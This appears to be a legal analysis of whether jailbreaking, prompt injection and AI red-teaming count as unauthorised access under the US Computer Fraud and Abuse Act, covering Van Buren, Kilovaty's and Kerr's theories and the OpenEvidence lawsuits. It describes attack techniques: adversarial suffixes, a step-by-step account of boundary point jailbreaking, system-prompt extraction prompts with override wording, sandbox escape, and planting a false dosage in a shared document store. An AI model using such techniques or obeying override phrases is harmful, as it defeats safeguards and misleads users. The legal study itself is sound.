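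If the vendor checks medical licence numbers and the tester types in a real doctor's number, she is much closer to someone using a stolen password. The Ninth Circuit's second ruling on David Nosal, in 2016, concerned the use of current employees' logins to collect confidential information from the firm he had left. The court held that this was access "without authorization", which it read in its ordinary sense of without permission, even though the software had accepted the logins. A tester who impersonates a real doctor should expect the vendor to rely on the Nosal case, although she would be opening her own account rather than entering someone else's.

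### A second account after a ban

The law is clearest, and least favourable to the tester, when a vendor tells someone in writing that they may no longer use a service and they open a new account. *Power Ventures* governs such cases in the Ninth Circuit. The court reaffirmed it in *hiQ*, a year after *Van Buren*, and described the gate in such cases as down, meaning that access is barred. Jones Day explains that the trial judge in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity also relied on *Power Ventures*. When the Ninth Circuit vacated her order in August 2026, Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the appeal depended on who had gained access, and left its rule on authorisation intact.

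Anyone could join Facebook, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished it from a public LinkedIn page because Facebook required a username and password. That distinction weakens a tester's argument that a vendor has never closed its chatbot because it is free and anyone can sign up.

A tester has a better argument if nobody clearly told her to stay away. Facebook wrote to Power directly, whereas a chatbot vendor's software may automatically suspend an account after a flagged prompt and send a standard notice. In a footnote in *Power Ventures*, the court recognised that an automatic, boilerplate revocation after a breach of terms could put its two rules in conflict, but it left that question open. It also said that getting round a blocked internet address is not enough by itself to make access unauthorised, because the person may not know about the block. A notice that closes one account is more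 ambiguous than a letter barring its owner from the service, but a tester who relies on that difference is taking a risk.

A researcher whose permission the vendor has withdrawn cannot regain it by borrowing a colleague's account, given what the court said about enlisting a third party. A colleague who independently runs tests on her own account is in a different position, because the vendor has not withdrawn her permission.

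Outside the Ninth Circuit the rule is less certain but probably similar. In *United States v. Shahulhameed* (2015), the Sixth Circuit held that a contractor acted without authorisation when he logged on after the client dismissed him and told him not to report to work. When NRA cited that case against Durenleau, the Third Circuit called it "wholly distinct" but did not criticise it.

### A contracted test that goes beyond its scope

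A testing contract gives permission and sets its limits. For example, a contract might allow a firm to test a shop's chatbot only on a practice server, during the last two weeks of May, and with every prompt typed by hand.

If the testers break from the practice server into the shop's live customer database, they enter a system that neither their contract nor their login allows them to use. This is the clearest violation, and it matches *Van Buren*'s example of Folder X, a folder the user has no access to. If their test login also opens the live database, only the contract bars them from it. A court would then have to decide whether a contractual limit alone can make access unauthorised, which *Van Buren* left open in footnote 8.

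If the testers stay on the practice server but use a program to send prompts, they have broken a rule about method. *Van Buren* supports their position, because the majority refused to make a person's right to information depend on the circumstances in which they obtain it. Using the results later in an advertisement is even less likely to violate the CFAA, because the government conceded in *Van Buren* that "exceeds authorized access" does not cover the later misuse of information.

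Testing into June is harder to classify. The permission has expired, as it had for the dismissed contractor in the Sixth Circuit, but nobody has told the testers to stop. *Van Buren* helps them less here, because they may no longer have any right to use the server.

A tester who misread an unclear contract may have another defence. The Third Circuit said that even if Badaczewski had lacked permission, it would have ruled for her because she believed she was doing what her supervisors wanted. The court would require a person to intentionally exceed their authorisation, not just intentionally enter the computer, which is more generous to defendants than the usual reading of the intent element. But this was a fallback argument in a footnote, so other courts may give it little weight.

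### The case for the owner

Vendors have a serious argument that the person who owns a computer decides who may enter it, and on what conditions. Property law has long worked this way. Thomas wrote in his dissent that a valet may park a customer's car but may not take it for a joyride. He also cited a standard legal illustration in which a landowner lets a neighbour draw water from a spring for his own use. If the neighbour enters through the same open gate to fetch water for someone the owner has refused, he is trespassing.

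Thomas accepted the gate metaphor but said that whether a gate is open can depend on circumstances. An employee may normally log in to her work laptop while travelling. He argued that if her employer tells her not to do so in a country with untrustworthy networks, she has no authorisation there, even though her password still works.

Stolen passwords are vendors' best argument against the view that only technical barriers count. A password works the same way for a thief as for the account's owner, yet everyone agrees that the thief is unauthorised. The reason must be that the company gave permission to someone else, so authorisation already depends partly on the company's decision. NRA adds that phishing (tricking people into giving up their credentials) requires no code-based hacking, and that a law limited to such hacking would leave employers exposed.

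The worry about fine print also does not apply to every vendor. Facebook emphasised in its *Brief in Opposition* (2017) that it had repeatedly told Power to stop before putting up technical barriers. A person who has read a letter telling them not to use a service can hardly complain that they were not warned.

The majority in *Van Buren* rejected the analogy with property law, saying that Congress passed the CFAA partly because older laws had failed to deal with computer crime. Justice Thomas, dissenting, reasonably answered that those laws failed because they required physical entry or the loss of an object, and that Congress did not object to an owner's right to set conditions. Under the majority's holding, a vendor can no longer argue that a user entitled to certain information exceeds authorised access by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose.

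The argument from passwords still shows that an owner chooses who may have access, but not that a customer with legitimate access becomes an intruder by asking a forbidden question. It therefore helps a vendor against a banned user or someone impersonating a doctor, but does little against an ordinary customer who breaks a rule about testing.

The Ninth Circuit pointed out in *hiQ* that website owners may have other claims, including breach of contract and trespass to chattels, a civil claim for interference with someone's movable property. A vendor that wants the CFAA's protection can require a login, check who is applying, and write to the people it wants to exclude. These steps take more work than adding a clause to the terms of use, but they also let a tester know whether she is authorised before she starts testing.

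## Is getting past a chatbot's refusals unauthorised access?

The woman who asked for a drug's dose logged in with her own password and typed into the box the vendor provides for customers. If she violated the CFAA, she did so by disguising her question to get past a refusal. No American court appears to have decided whether doing that violates the statute.

One lawsuit came close to answering this question. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical chatbot for doctors, accused its rival Doximity of using prompt injection to extract confidential information. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the CFAA claim go ahead in January 2026, but the companies settled in October, according to a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026, *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*). OpenEvidence had also accused Doximity's staff of posing as doctors to gain access, so the claim did not depend on prompt injection alone.

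In August 2026 a Connecticut judge penalised a man whose court filings contained hidden white text telling any AI that read them to side with him. In *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, Bush and Gray (2026) say this is apparently the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. The judge relied on rules about good faith in court documents, which have no bearing on what the CFAA means.

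### Kilovaty's four premises

The fullest argument that getting past a refusal violates the CFAA comes from the law professor Ido Kilovaty. Kilovaty (2025), in *Hacking Generative AI*, develops a case that he had summarised in his article of 2024. It has four premises:

1. A chatbot's restrictions on content are code.
2. Code that keeps a user from doing or seeing something is a gate of the kind the Supreme Court described in *Van Buren*.
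3. A user who knowingly and intentionally bypasses that code acts without authorisation.
4. The text that the chatbot then generates is information obtained from a protected computer.

Kilovaty gives the example of a chatbot that refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving. Researchers added an adversarial suffix, a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate the model, and the chatbot wrote the post. In his view, the suffix bypassed the code, its strange form showed that the researchers meant to bypass it, and the post was the information they obtained.

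He described the offence in 2024 as access without authorisation and in 2025 as access in excess of authorisation. The later description fits an account holder better, since she has permission to use the chatbot. The choice also matters because the offences of causing damage in § 1030(a)(5)(B) and (C) apply only to people who access a computer without authorisation.

### Is a refusal made of code?

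The first premise is plainly true of a separate filter, but less obviously true of a system prompt written in ordinary language or a refusal that the model learned in training. Training adjusted the model's numerical parameters until it tended to decline requests like the one for this drug's dose. No programmer wrote a specific rule to withhold it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a model learns an approximate boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Better training data can sharpen the boundary, but no model generalises perfectly.

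A judge might not care about this difference, since the parameters run as software no matter who or what set them. But if "code" includes everything that shapes a model's answers, it also includes the model's tendency to write short paragraphs, and a customer who got the chatbot to write longer ones would have bypassed code too. The first premise is true only in a sense so broad that it proves very little, so the argument has to rest on the second.

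### Barriers and speed bumps

Kilovaty reads *Van Buren* as setting a test of whether a technological gate keeps a person out of part of a computer. This goes further than the Court did, because the majority left open whether a gate has to be technological and never held that every technological restriction is a gate.

In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr (2016) argues that the law should separate real barriers, which can make access a trespass, from speed bumps, which only make it less convenient. He had once defined unauthorised access as circumventing "code-based restrictions", but found that formula too vague to apply. He replaces it with an authentication test, under which the owner must make access depend on who the user is and the user must get round that check. Kilovaty's second premise is close to the formula Kerr gave up.

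Kerr's examples show how many kinds of code-based restriction can count as speed bumps. The New York Times used to let a visitor read ten articles a month, counting them with a cookie in the visitor's browser. A reader who deleted the cookie could go on reading. Kerr considers this access authorised, even though the newspaper used code to withhold particular articles and the reader knew exactly what deleting the cookie would do. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle in which a website shows distorted letters and asks the visitor to type them, resembles a password gate, but the site shows everyone the password. Kerr considers access by software that solves CAPTCHAs authorised too, though with more hesitation.

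A refusal has more in common with the newspaper's article limit than with a password. The woman passed the vendor's identity check when she logged in. She got the refusal later, and anyone who asked the same question would normally have got it too. The refusal is a rule about what the system outputs to users the vendor has already let in.

Kilovaty concedes that Kerr's distinction is hard to apply to generative AI, and asks how good the code would have to be to count as a real barrier. But Kerr's test doesn't depend on strength. Under it, a short, guessable password counts as a barrier, while a web address ending in a long serial number does not. CNAS reports that by January 2026 one set of Anthropic's defences had withstood 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours, without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, meaning added text that works on many different requests. Even a safeguard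 this impressive would have to check who was asking to count as a barrier under Kerr's test.

Kerr's test is a proposal that courts are free to reject, and parts of his article help vendors. He admits that technology alone cannot settle close cases. A stolen login cookie and a hard-to-guess web address are both long strings that a browser sends to a website, but people understand only the cookie as a kind of password. If people came to understand a refusal as a barrier like a password requirement, courts might treat it as one. A vendor would struggle to show that people understand refusals this way while it invites customers to edit and resend blocked messages, as Anthropic does.

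Some refusals do depend on identity. Suppose a vendor provides detailed answers about viruses only to biologists whose credentials it has checked. An ordinary customer who gets these answers through prompting has bypassed a restriction that involves authentication, and the vendor's case against her is considerably stronger. She can still reply that she never entered the biologists' version of the service and only got the same answers from her own version. CNAS recommends limiting access by verified identity as one response to serious jailbreaks, so cases like this may become common.

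### When the same prompt gets two answers

The randomness in a chatbot's answers fits badly with a test on which a gate is either up or down.

Suppose a chatbot refuses a certain prompt nine times in ten. A customer who sends it ten times has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one answer. Suppose one customer gets the answer after several refusals, and another sends the same words to the same model and gets the same answer on the first try. If a refusal closes a gate, only the persistent customer went through a closed one. But if the gate was closed to both of them all along, the lucky customer also went through it, without ever seeing a refusal.

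Vendors can fairly reply that guessing passwords also takes luck. A thief who guesses a password on the ten-thousandth try cannot claim that the system was open, so randomness alone does not reduce a barrier to a mere inconvenience.

A correct password guess, however, matches a credential that the owner gave to somebody else, whereas a successful prompt matches nobody's credential. The guess also lets the thief take that person's place until someone changes the password, while the prompt may fail the next time. Kerr imagines a website that demands a secret password but announces that it is either "red" or "green". He thinks this blurs the line between a speed bump and an authentication gate, and that owners can easily avoid the problem by authenticating people properly. A chatbot that answers one request in ten and lets the customer keep asking blurs the line in much the same way.

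A separate filter can block the same text every time, which makes it look more like a gate. Attackers then change the text. CNAS describes one way to do this, called boundary point jailbreaking, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed in February 2026. The attacker starts with a batch of harmful prompts that the system always refuses and adds random distortions until some get through. The share that gets through serves as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while improving the attack text to keep the score high, until the undistorted prompts work.

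This looks far more like picking a lock than a scene in a novel does, and it would be excellent evidence of intent. Under Kerr's test, though, the effort spent getting past a restriction does not make it a barrier. He discusses a man who helped design a program that guessed serial numbers in AT&T's web addresses and collected information from more than 100,000 of them. Kerr thinks those visits were authorised, because AT&T had not put the pages behind a login. The Third Circuit reversed the man's conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong place, so it did not rule on authorisation.

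### The argument from SQL injection

Kilovaty's comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection is easier to grasp than his premises and may persuade more judges. Both techniques use carefully written input to make a system do something its code normally prevents. Kerr described SQL injection as "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty concludes there is a strong case for treating prompt injection the same way.

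Kerr's reasons are harder to apply to a chatbot's refusals. He objects to SQL injection because it uses a flaw to get from a public web page into the private database behind it. He compares it to the worm that Robert Morris released in 1988, which exploited flaws in ordinary programs to enter computers where Morris had no account. In both cases the attacker got into a database or computer that they couldn't access before, while the woman with the drug question got a different answer from the model she was already using.

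Kerr adds that Morris used those programs in ways unrelated to their "intended function", and a vendor could likewise argue that it never intended its chatbot to give out this dose. But Van Buren won even though Georgia never intended its police database to be used for checking on a stranger's acquaintance. Kerr uses the phrase to explain how an intruder got in. If it covered every unwelcome use by someone who already had access, it would bring back the purpose-based test that the Supreme Court rejected.

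The technical objection that David C raised for developers matters here too. An SQL injection crosses a boundary between commands and data that the programmers could have enforced, but a language model has no such boundary for a prompt to cross.

Some lawyers prefer to compare prompt injection with social engineering, the practice of deceiving people into giving up information or access. Millendorf makes this comparison in the title of *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI*, but he also writes that getting an AI to do what it should not is in one sense "the same as all other hacking". Albert and colleagues note that the legal risks of social engineering rarely come from the CFAA. An obvious exception is when someone tricks an employee into revealing a password and then logs in with it, because that person has entered the computer without permission. Even under this comparison,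 then, whether the CFAA applies depends on what the deception gave access to.

Comparing jailbreaks to SQL injection could also be awkward for vendors, who may then have to explain why they did not do more to stop jailbreaks. *Ignore Prior Instructions* notes that the Federal Trade Commission has expected companies to defend against SQL injection, and that in 2003 it settled with the clothing company Guess over the company's failure to protect customers from such attacks.

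### Knowledge and information

Kilovaty's third premise separates people who attack a chatbot from those who stumble past a restriction. A string of meaningless symbols is good evidence that someone meant to get past the restriction. A request for a scene in a novel is weaker evidence, since novelists make such requests innocently. But even a confession of intent would not make the access unauthorised if there was no gate to get past. Van Buren knew that his department forbade the search he ran, and the Supreme Court still held that he had not exceeded his authorised access.

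Sacharoff, a law professor, argues in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime* that courts and scholars have concentrated too much on the words "without authorization", wrongly proposed a test based on code, and neglected the defendant's state of mind. Considering state of mind could protect a customer who took a refusal as a hint to rephrase. It would help a red-teamer less, because her log may record that she knew she was getting past a safeguard. Sacharoff doubts that better interpretation can fix the offence and suggests that abolishing it would probably be best.

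The fourth premise, that generated text counts as information obtained, seems the safest. Courts interpret "obtains information" broadly, and Albert and colleagues say that merely observing data is probably enough. Kilovaty adds that it makes little difference whether a computer stored the information or generated it on the spot.

For an account holder, it may matter that the model generated the text rather than retrieving it from storage. The statute's definition of exceeding authorised access covers only information "in the computer". A file is in the computer before anyone opens it, but the passage giving the drug's dose did not exist until the model wrote it. The vendor could answer that the fact was already in the model's parameters, which is reasonable if the dose is well known but weak if the model made it up. The vendor could also answer that the finished passage was briefly in the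 server's memory. But everything a computer sends out passes through its memory, so that reading would strip "in the computer" of most of its meaning.

### Prosecuting only the grave cases

Kilovaty proposes ways to distinguish serious manipulation of a chatbot from trivial manipulation, such as getting it to tell a rude joke. Prosecutors would then pursue only a limited set of cases, for example those involving malicious code or sexual images of children. He also suggests that the law may need a new approach to authorisation that depends more on the user's mental state and what the chatbot produced than on how good the barrier was.

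This is sensible as policy, but the CFAA gives a court little basis for it. As Kilovaty acknowledges, the statute grades this offence partly by the value of the information, not by how dangerous it is. Whether a user accessed a closed part of a computer cannot depend on what she asked about. If getting a chatbot to reveal a bomb recipe counts as unauthorised access, so does getting a shop's chatbot to make a joke the shop told it not to make.

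That leaves prosecutors to choose the serious cases, but in 2012 the Ninth Circuit objected to reading the CFAA broadly and trusting prosecutors to ignore minor violations. Prosecutors' restraint also wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. A vendor embarrassed by a tester's report could sue on Kilovaty's theory over even a trivial jailbreak, if it could show the required harm. And safety testers most need to try the gravest requests, so a rule aimed at grave content would apply to many testers.

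### What is an "area" of a language model?

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar have written the most careful analysis of how *Van Buren* applies to prompts, and their views have changed. In 2020, before the Supreme Court decided the case, Siva Kumar and colleagues considered whether eight kinds of attack by a paying customer of an image-recognition service would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act under each of the two readings that then divided the appeals courts. The narrow reading required getting past a technical barrier, while the broad one also counted breaches of terms of use.

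On the narrow reading, none of the attacks that worked only through queries was a violation. A customer could copy the model by studying its answers, or infer private facts about the people in its training data, without bypassing any barrier. Attacks on the software underneath the model were violations on either reading. On the broad reading, copying the model was a possible violation, and making it do a task its creators never intended was clearly a violation. Siva Kumar and colleagues expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrow reading and thought this would improve security, because companies that could not rely on their terms of use would have to build better defences.

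The Court largely ruled as the four authors had expected. Yet in 2024 three of them wrote that a "reasonable case" could be made that prompt injection violates the CFAA, even when the tester acts in good faith. Part of the reason may be that the technology had changed. The image service in the earlier paper answered every query, whereas a chatbot refuses some, and the vendor can call those refusals a barrier. The other reason is the language of *Van Buren*, which made liability depend on whether an area of a computer is off limits.

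The Court's examples of areas were files, folders and databases. Albert and colleagues ask what the areas of a language model would be. The box where users type might be one area and the model another. Someone who used the box to extract confidential training data would then have moved from an open area into a closed one. This division has a serious flaw. Every message goes to the model, so even a customer who typed "hello" would be entering a closed area without authorisation.

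Albert and colleagues find two readings of *Van Buren*. One, which can be called the entering reading, relies on passages that describe access in almost physical terms. The Court quoted an earlier decision about a person "entering an area of the computer" to which their authorisation does not extend. On this reading, a customer who only types prompts has not entered anywhere new, even if the answer contains something confidential. Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and fools someone inside into telling him a secret.

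The obtaining reading relies on the Court's statement that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information "located in particular areas of the computer" that are off limits. On this view, it does not matter whether the person entered those areas to get it. Albert and colleagues add that "off limits" might refer to a login, a safety filter or even a term of use.

The Court probably never noticed the difference between the readings, because they give the same result for folders. An employee gets the document in Folder X by opening Folder X. The readings give different results only when something inside the computer can retrieve information and provide it, as a language model can.

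Albert and colleagues conclude that liability for a user who already has access is plausible but unsettled. They find liability much clearer when the user has no permission to use the chatbot at all. They also raise the possibility that a language model is just a powerful kind of database, with no separate areas, and say that this would widen liability. For an account holder, it seems more likely to narrow it, because if the whole model is a single area that she is allowed to use, no part of it is closed to her.

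### Five things a user might get

The table applies both readings to a customer with an ordinary account. No court has ruled on any of these situations, so the entries are predictions.

| What the customer gets | If she must enter a closed area | If obtaining off-limits information is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text, such as a recipe for a bomb | No violation | Weak case for the vendor |
| A passage memorised from the training data | Probably no violation | Arguable |
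| The system prompt | Probably no violation | Fairly strong case for the vendor |
| Another customer's data from a database | Probably a violation if a login separates customers' records | Probably a violation if a login separates them |
| The results of commands run on the vendor's machine | A violation if the commands reach beyond the space provided for users | The same |

Kilovaty's argument is weakest for harmful text, the content that worries him most. Such text fits poorly even under the obtaining reading, because it was not "located" in any area before the model composed it.

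A memorised passage was in some sense already in the computer, which improves the vendor's position. As with Folder X in *Van Buren*, it would not help the customer to show that she could have got the same text elsewhere. But a model does not store memorised text separately. The same parameters that reproduce a newspaper article also help to write a birthday poem, so the vendor would struggle to identify which part of the computer was closed to the customer.

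The system prompt is a specific text that the vendor wrote, stored and chose to hide, so "off limits" describes it reasonably well. The customer still has a good answer on the entering reading, because the vendor's software gives the model the system prompt together with her message, and she does not need to go anywhere to reach it. She can add that security guidance tells developers not to treat system prompts as secret, though that guidance is more about what is prudent for developers than about what customers are permitted to do.

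Obtaining another customer's data is more serious, and the comparison with SQL injection is strongest here. If each customer must log in and may see only her own orders, the vendor has authenticated her for those records and closed the rest to her. A message that causes the chatbot to query the whole database gets her past that limit. If access means entering a system, she could object that the chatbot opened the database, not her, but the Ninth Circuit's treatment of an AI agent as its user's tool weakens that objection.

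The result might change if the chatbot needed no login and showed an order to anyone who typed its number. That would resemble AT&T's web addresses, which Kerr considers open to the public even though they revealed private information. A tester who wants to prove such a leak can avoid the problem by opening two accounts herself and trying to read one account's data from the other, if the vendor allows her to have both.

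Running commands can be lawful. Many chatbots give the user a sandbox, a sealed-off space on the vendor's machine where the model can run code. A customer who uses it to sort a spreadsheet is doing what the vendor invited her to do. But if she gets the model to run a command that escapes the sandbox and reads the server's files, she has entered a closed area by exploiting a flaw, much as Morris did, even though she made the request in English.

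She might still argue that the vendor's own software, and not she, entered the other computer. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) also describes which machine contacts the other computer as potentially critical. But a distinction that helped Perplexity would be unlikely to protect a person who deliberately wrote the instruction to break out.

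### The First Amendment

Albert and colleagues also consider a constitutional defence. The First Amendment protects speech, and a prompt is usually a few sentences of English. Courts have extended that protection to source code, although they allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. A court that saw a constitutional problem in punishing people for prompts could avoid it by reading the CFAA narrowly.

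Their argument mainly concerns § 1030(a)(5)(A), which punishes causing damage by transmitting "a program, information, code, or command". They expect a court to apply at least intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They doubt that a claim based on a phrase like "Ignore your instructions" would survive that scrutiny.

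The nearest case they found dates from 2008. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a conference talk on how to ride Boston's underground for free, and the transit authority claimed that the talk would itself be a harmful transmission under the CFAA. At a hearing, the judge suggested that this reading was too broad and that the statute's words had a more technical meaning. The parties then settled, so there is no written opinion to cite. The comparison is also limited because the students planned to speak to people, which is a much more familiar kind of speech than typing to a machine.

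That difference suggests the defence is weak. The appeals court in New York has held that instructions had no First Amendment protection when the seller intended users to follow them without thinking. A prompt looks rather like such an instruction when someone sends it because she knows what it will make the model do. The First Amendment also does not protect fraud or blackmail, though both consist of words. The defence is weaker still against a claim under § 1030(a)(2)(C), which does not mention transmitting anything. Albert and colleagues acknowledge that First Amendment challenges to the CFAA have not been particularly successful.

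Free speech may matter more as a reason for courts to apply the CFAA cautiously than as a complete defence. The researchers who planned to create fictitious profiles on job sites challenged the CFAA under the First Amendment in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, later renamed *Sandvig v. Barr*, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia. In 2020 the judge held that the statute did not cover their plans and dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protected them. A tester could also win because the statute does not cover the testing, without a ruling on the First Amendment.

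### Reading an unclear criminal law narrowly

Under the rule of lenity, courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The rule rests on the principles that people should be able to find out what is a crime before they act, and that legislatures, not judges, should create crimes. It suits this dispute well because few customers could learn from the words "exceeds authorized access" that rewording a refused question might be a federal offence, and experts who have studied the phrase for years disagree about it. Lenity favours the entering reading, under which typing into a permitted box is lawful unless the message gives access to something else.

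Perplexity benefited from the rule of lenity in the Ninth Circuit, but judges apply it only when the ordinary methods of interpretation leave a doubt, and Supreme Court justices disagree about how serious the doubt must be. The majority in *Van Buren* said it did not need the rule, because the text and structure of the statute already supported its reading. A judge who accepted the comparison with SQL injection might find the statute equally clear in the vendor's favour.

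Kerr has also argued that courts should read the CFAA narrowly to keep it from being unconstitutionally vague, meaning that it gives people too little idea of what it forbids. Trial judges have often left "authorization" undefined, or told jurors only that it means permission. Kerr cites a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults about various uses of a computer. Most respondents thought an employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons lacked authorisation, yet 60% would not have punished him and another 32% would have given him the equivalent of a parking ticket. If a judge left the word undefined in a jailbreaking case, jurors who saw nothing criminal in asking for a drug's dose could still find that the vendor had not authorised the woman to have it.

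## Information, damage and loss: the OpenEvidence lawsuits

Even if a court held that the woman who asked for a drug's dose had no right to get past the refusal, a vendor suing her under the CFAA would still have to show that she obtained information and, in nearly every private suit, that she caused a loss of at least $5,000.

OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, raised both points in lawsuits against three competitors in 2025. It sued Pathway Medical in February, and Doximity and Veracity Health in June. The defendants were not safety researchers, but OpenEvidence accused Pathway of opening an account and trying to talk the chatbot into revealing its instructions, which a tester might well do too.

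### What OpenEvidence alleged

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), filed against Pathway, describes two versions of the company's chatbot. Members of the public could ask two questions a week of a model trained on a smaller dataset. Health professionals could ask unlimited questions of a more powerful model. To register, they had to enter a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number that a US government agency assigns to healthcare providers.

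According to OpenEvidence, Louis Mullie, a co-founder of Pathway who lives in Canada, registered in September 2024 with the identifier of a real medical professional in Pensacola, Florida. On or around 9 November he allegedly sent "dozens" of prompts seeking the system prompt. Several looked like medical questions. One asked about the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, then told the chatbot to ignore that question and give its system prompt. Another asked what "medication" would make an AI answer questions as OpenEvidence did, with a note explaining that "medication" meant instruction.

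Mullie also allegedly typed "Haha pwned!!", gaming slang for humiliating an opponent. OpenEvidence treated the phrase as proof of malice. But it is also a stock example in articles about prompt injection, two of which the company cites, so Mullie may simply have been copying a known test. Either way, he would have had trouble claiming he found the chatbot's instructions by accident.

OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test a competitor's chatbot to see how well it performs, and compared this to tasting a rival's soft drink. It compared prompt injection to sneaking into the rival's premises, or impersonating a trusted colleague, to get the recipe. The impersonation comparison fits the allegation about the identifier, but the sneaking comparison fits less well, because typing questions into a chat window is more like repeatedly asking a shop assistant what is in the drink.

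OpenEvidence sent Pathway a cease-and-desist letter on 19 December 2024. The company alleged that Pathway used the service again after the letter, while engineers were adding measures to block its accounts. OpenEvidence put the cost of the investigation and the new measures at "well over $5,000". It sued for computer fraud and added trade-secret, contract, copyright and unfair-competition claims.

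### How Pathway replied

In June 2025 Pathway Medical asked the court to dismiss the case. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) reduces the alleged campaign to "a single 15-minute chat" on a public platform. That may be consistent with OpenEvidence's count of two dozen prompts, which would mean about one every 37 seconds.

Pathway's best argument was that it got nothing. It said that the chatbot had answered with variations on a statement that the question was outside its scope, and that OpenEvidence had quoted the prompts but left out the replies. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had obtained all or part of the system prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something a plaintiff suspects but does not know first-hand. OpenEvidence ran the servers, so one would expect it to know what its chatbot had told Mullie's account. Its explanation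 was that Pathway might have used other accounts under false names.

Pathway was less convincing when it argued that the service was open to the public. An unregistered visitor could ask only two questions a week, so sending two dozen prompts would have taken 12 weeks, and the answers would have come from the weaker model. Pathway added that Mullie was a licensed doctor in Canada with no American identifier, that he had registered under his real name, and that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had posed as a doctor to open an account with Pathway. Whether the false identifier made Mullie's access unauthorised is a separate question from how much loss the access caused OpenEvidence.

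Pathway argued that the chat had not damaged, slowed or altered any system. OpenEvidence had spent money on blocking a competitor's accounts, and Pathway argued that the CFAA does not compensate a company for that.

### How the three suits ended

No court ruled on whether these allegations amounted to computer fraud. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway. It kept the right to refile the claims and planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, it told a federal court in California that it had settled with Veracity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

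That left the Doximity suit. When it began, *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection to Steal AI Trade Secrets* suggested that it could set a precedent. Doximity answered that OpenEvidence was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, and brought claims of its own.

The January 2026 order that let OpenEvidence's computer-fraud claim go ahead dismissed only its claim for trespass to chattels, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to Doximity's accounts. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they make a plausible claim. The order therefore did not establish that prompt injection is computer fraud, or that OpenEvidence had suffered the required loss. Both questions might have gone to trial, but the parties settled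 first, as Hughes (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

### Obtaining information

The CFAA's main offence requires a person to obtain "information", which need not be secret or valuable. Pathway Medical argued that the computer-fraud claim failed because it had obtained nothing proprietary. That is a good defence to a trade-secret claim, but the CFAA does not use the word "proprietary". A model's ordinary answer about an antibiotic is information and, strictly speaking, a refusal is too.

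What a plaintiff has to show depends on why the access was unauthorised. If the false identifier meant that Mullie had no permission to use the professional version, he obtained all the information he read there without authorisation, including any harmless medical answers. If he was entitled to use that version and exceeded his permission only by seeking the system prompt, OpenEvidence would have to show that he obtained some of the prompt, not just that he asked for it.

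An honest account holder whose jailbreaks all fail therefore has a strong defence to a private suit. She has somewhat less protection from prosecution, because § 1030(b) also punishes attempts. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that getting the information would have been a crime.

A vendor could also struggle to prove that an apparently successful attack worked. A model asked for its system prompt may invent a plausible one, and the tester usually can't tell the difference. To prove that the tester obtained the real prompt, the vendor would have to let the court compare it with the model's output. Pathway Medical complained that OpenEvidence had not disclosed its system prompt even under seal, which would have let the court see it but not the public.

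### What counts as damage

In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), the Sixth Circuit explained what the CFAA means by damage, which is the impairment of data or systems. During a labour dispute with Pulte, a housebuilder, the union organised large numbers of phone calls and emails to the company. The calls filled voicemail boxes and stopped other callers from reaching its sales offices, and the emails stopped some employees from using their accounts normally.

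The court held that a transmission causes damage if it weakens a sound computer system or "diminishes a plaintiff's ability to use data or a system". Pulte could not use its systems properly, which was enough for its claim of intentional damage to go ahead even though the union had not broken into anything or destroyed any files.

Pulte's other claim, that the union had accessed its computers without authorisation, failed because the company let the public phone and email it. Having an ordinary account may likewise defeat a claim that a tester lacked authorised access, but it does not defeat a claim under § 1030(a)(5)(A), which depends on whether the tester had permission to cause the *damage*.

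A tester could cause damage of this kind by overloading a chatbot. A large vendor would hardly notice 10,000 prompts sent over an eight-hour night, roughly one every three seconds, but the same traffic might make a small clinic's chatbot unusable. The offence requires intent to cause damage, so a tester who misjudged the clinic's capacity would have a defence, unlike one who set out to crash the service. That defence weakens if the tester leaves the program running after the clinic writes to say that patients can't get through.

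Tests can also change what other people see. Suppose a chatbot answers from a document store that several customers share, and a tester adds a false dosage to see whether the chatbot will repeat it. Other customers may receive the false figure, so the tester has impaired the integrity of the data. A prompt that makes a chatbot cancel a stranger's order or delete a record also impairs the integrity of data.

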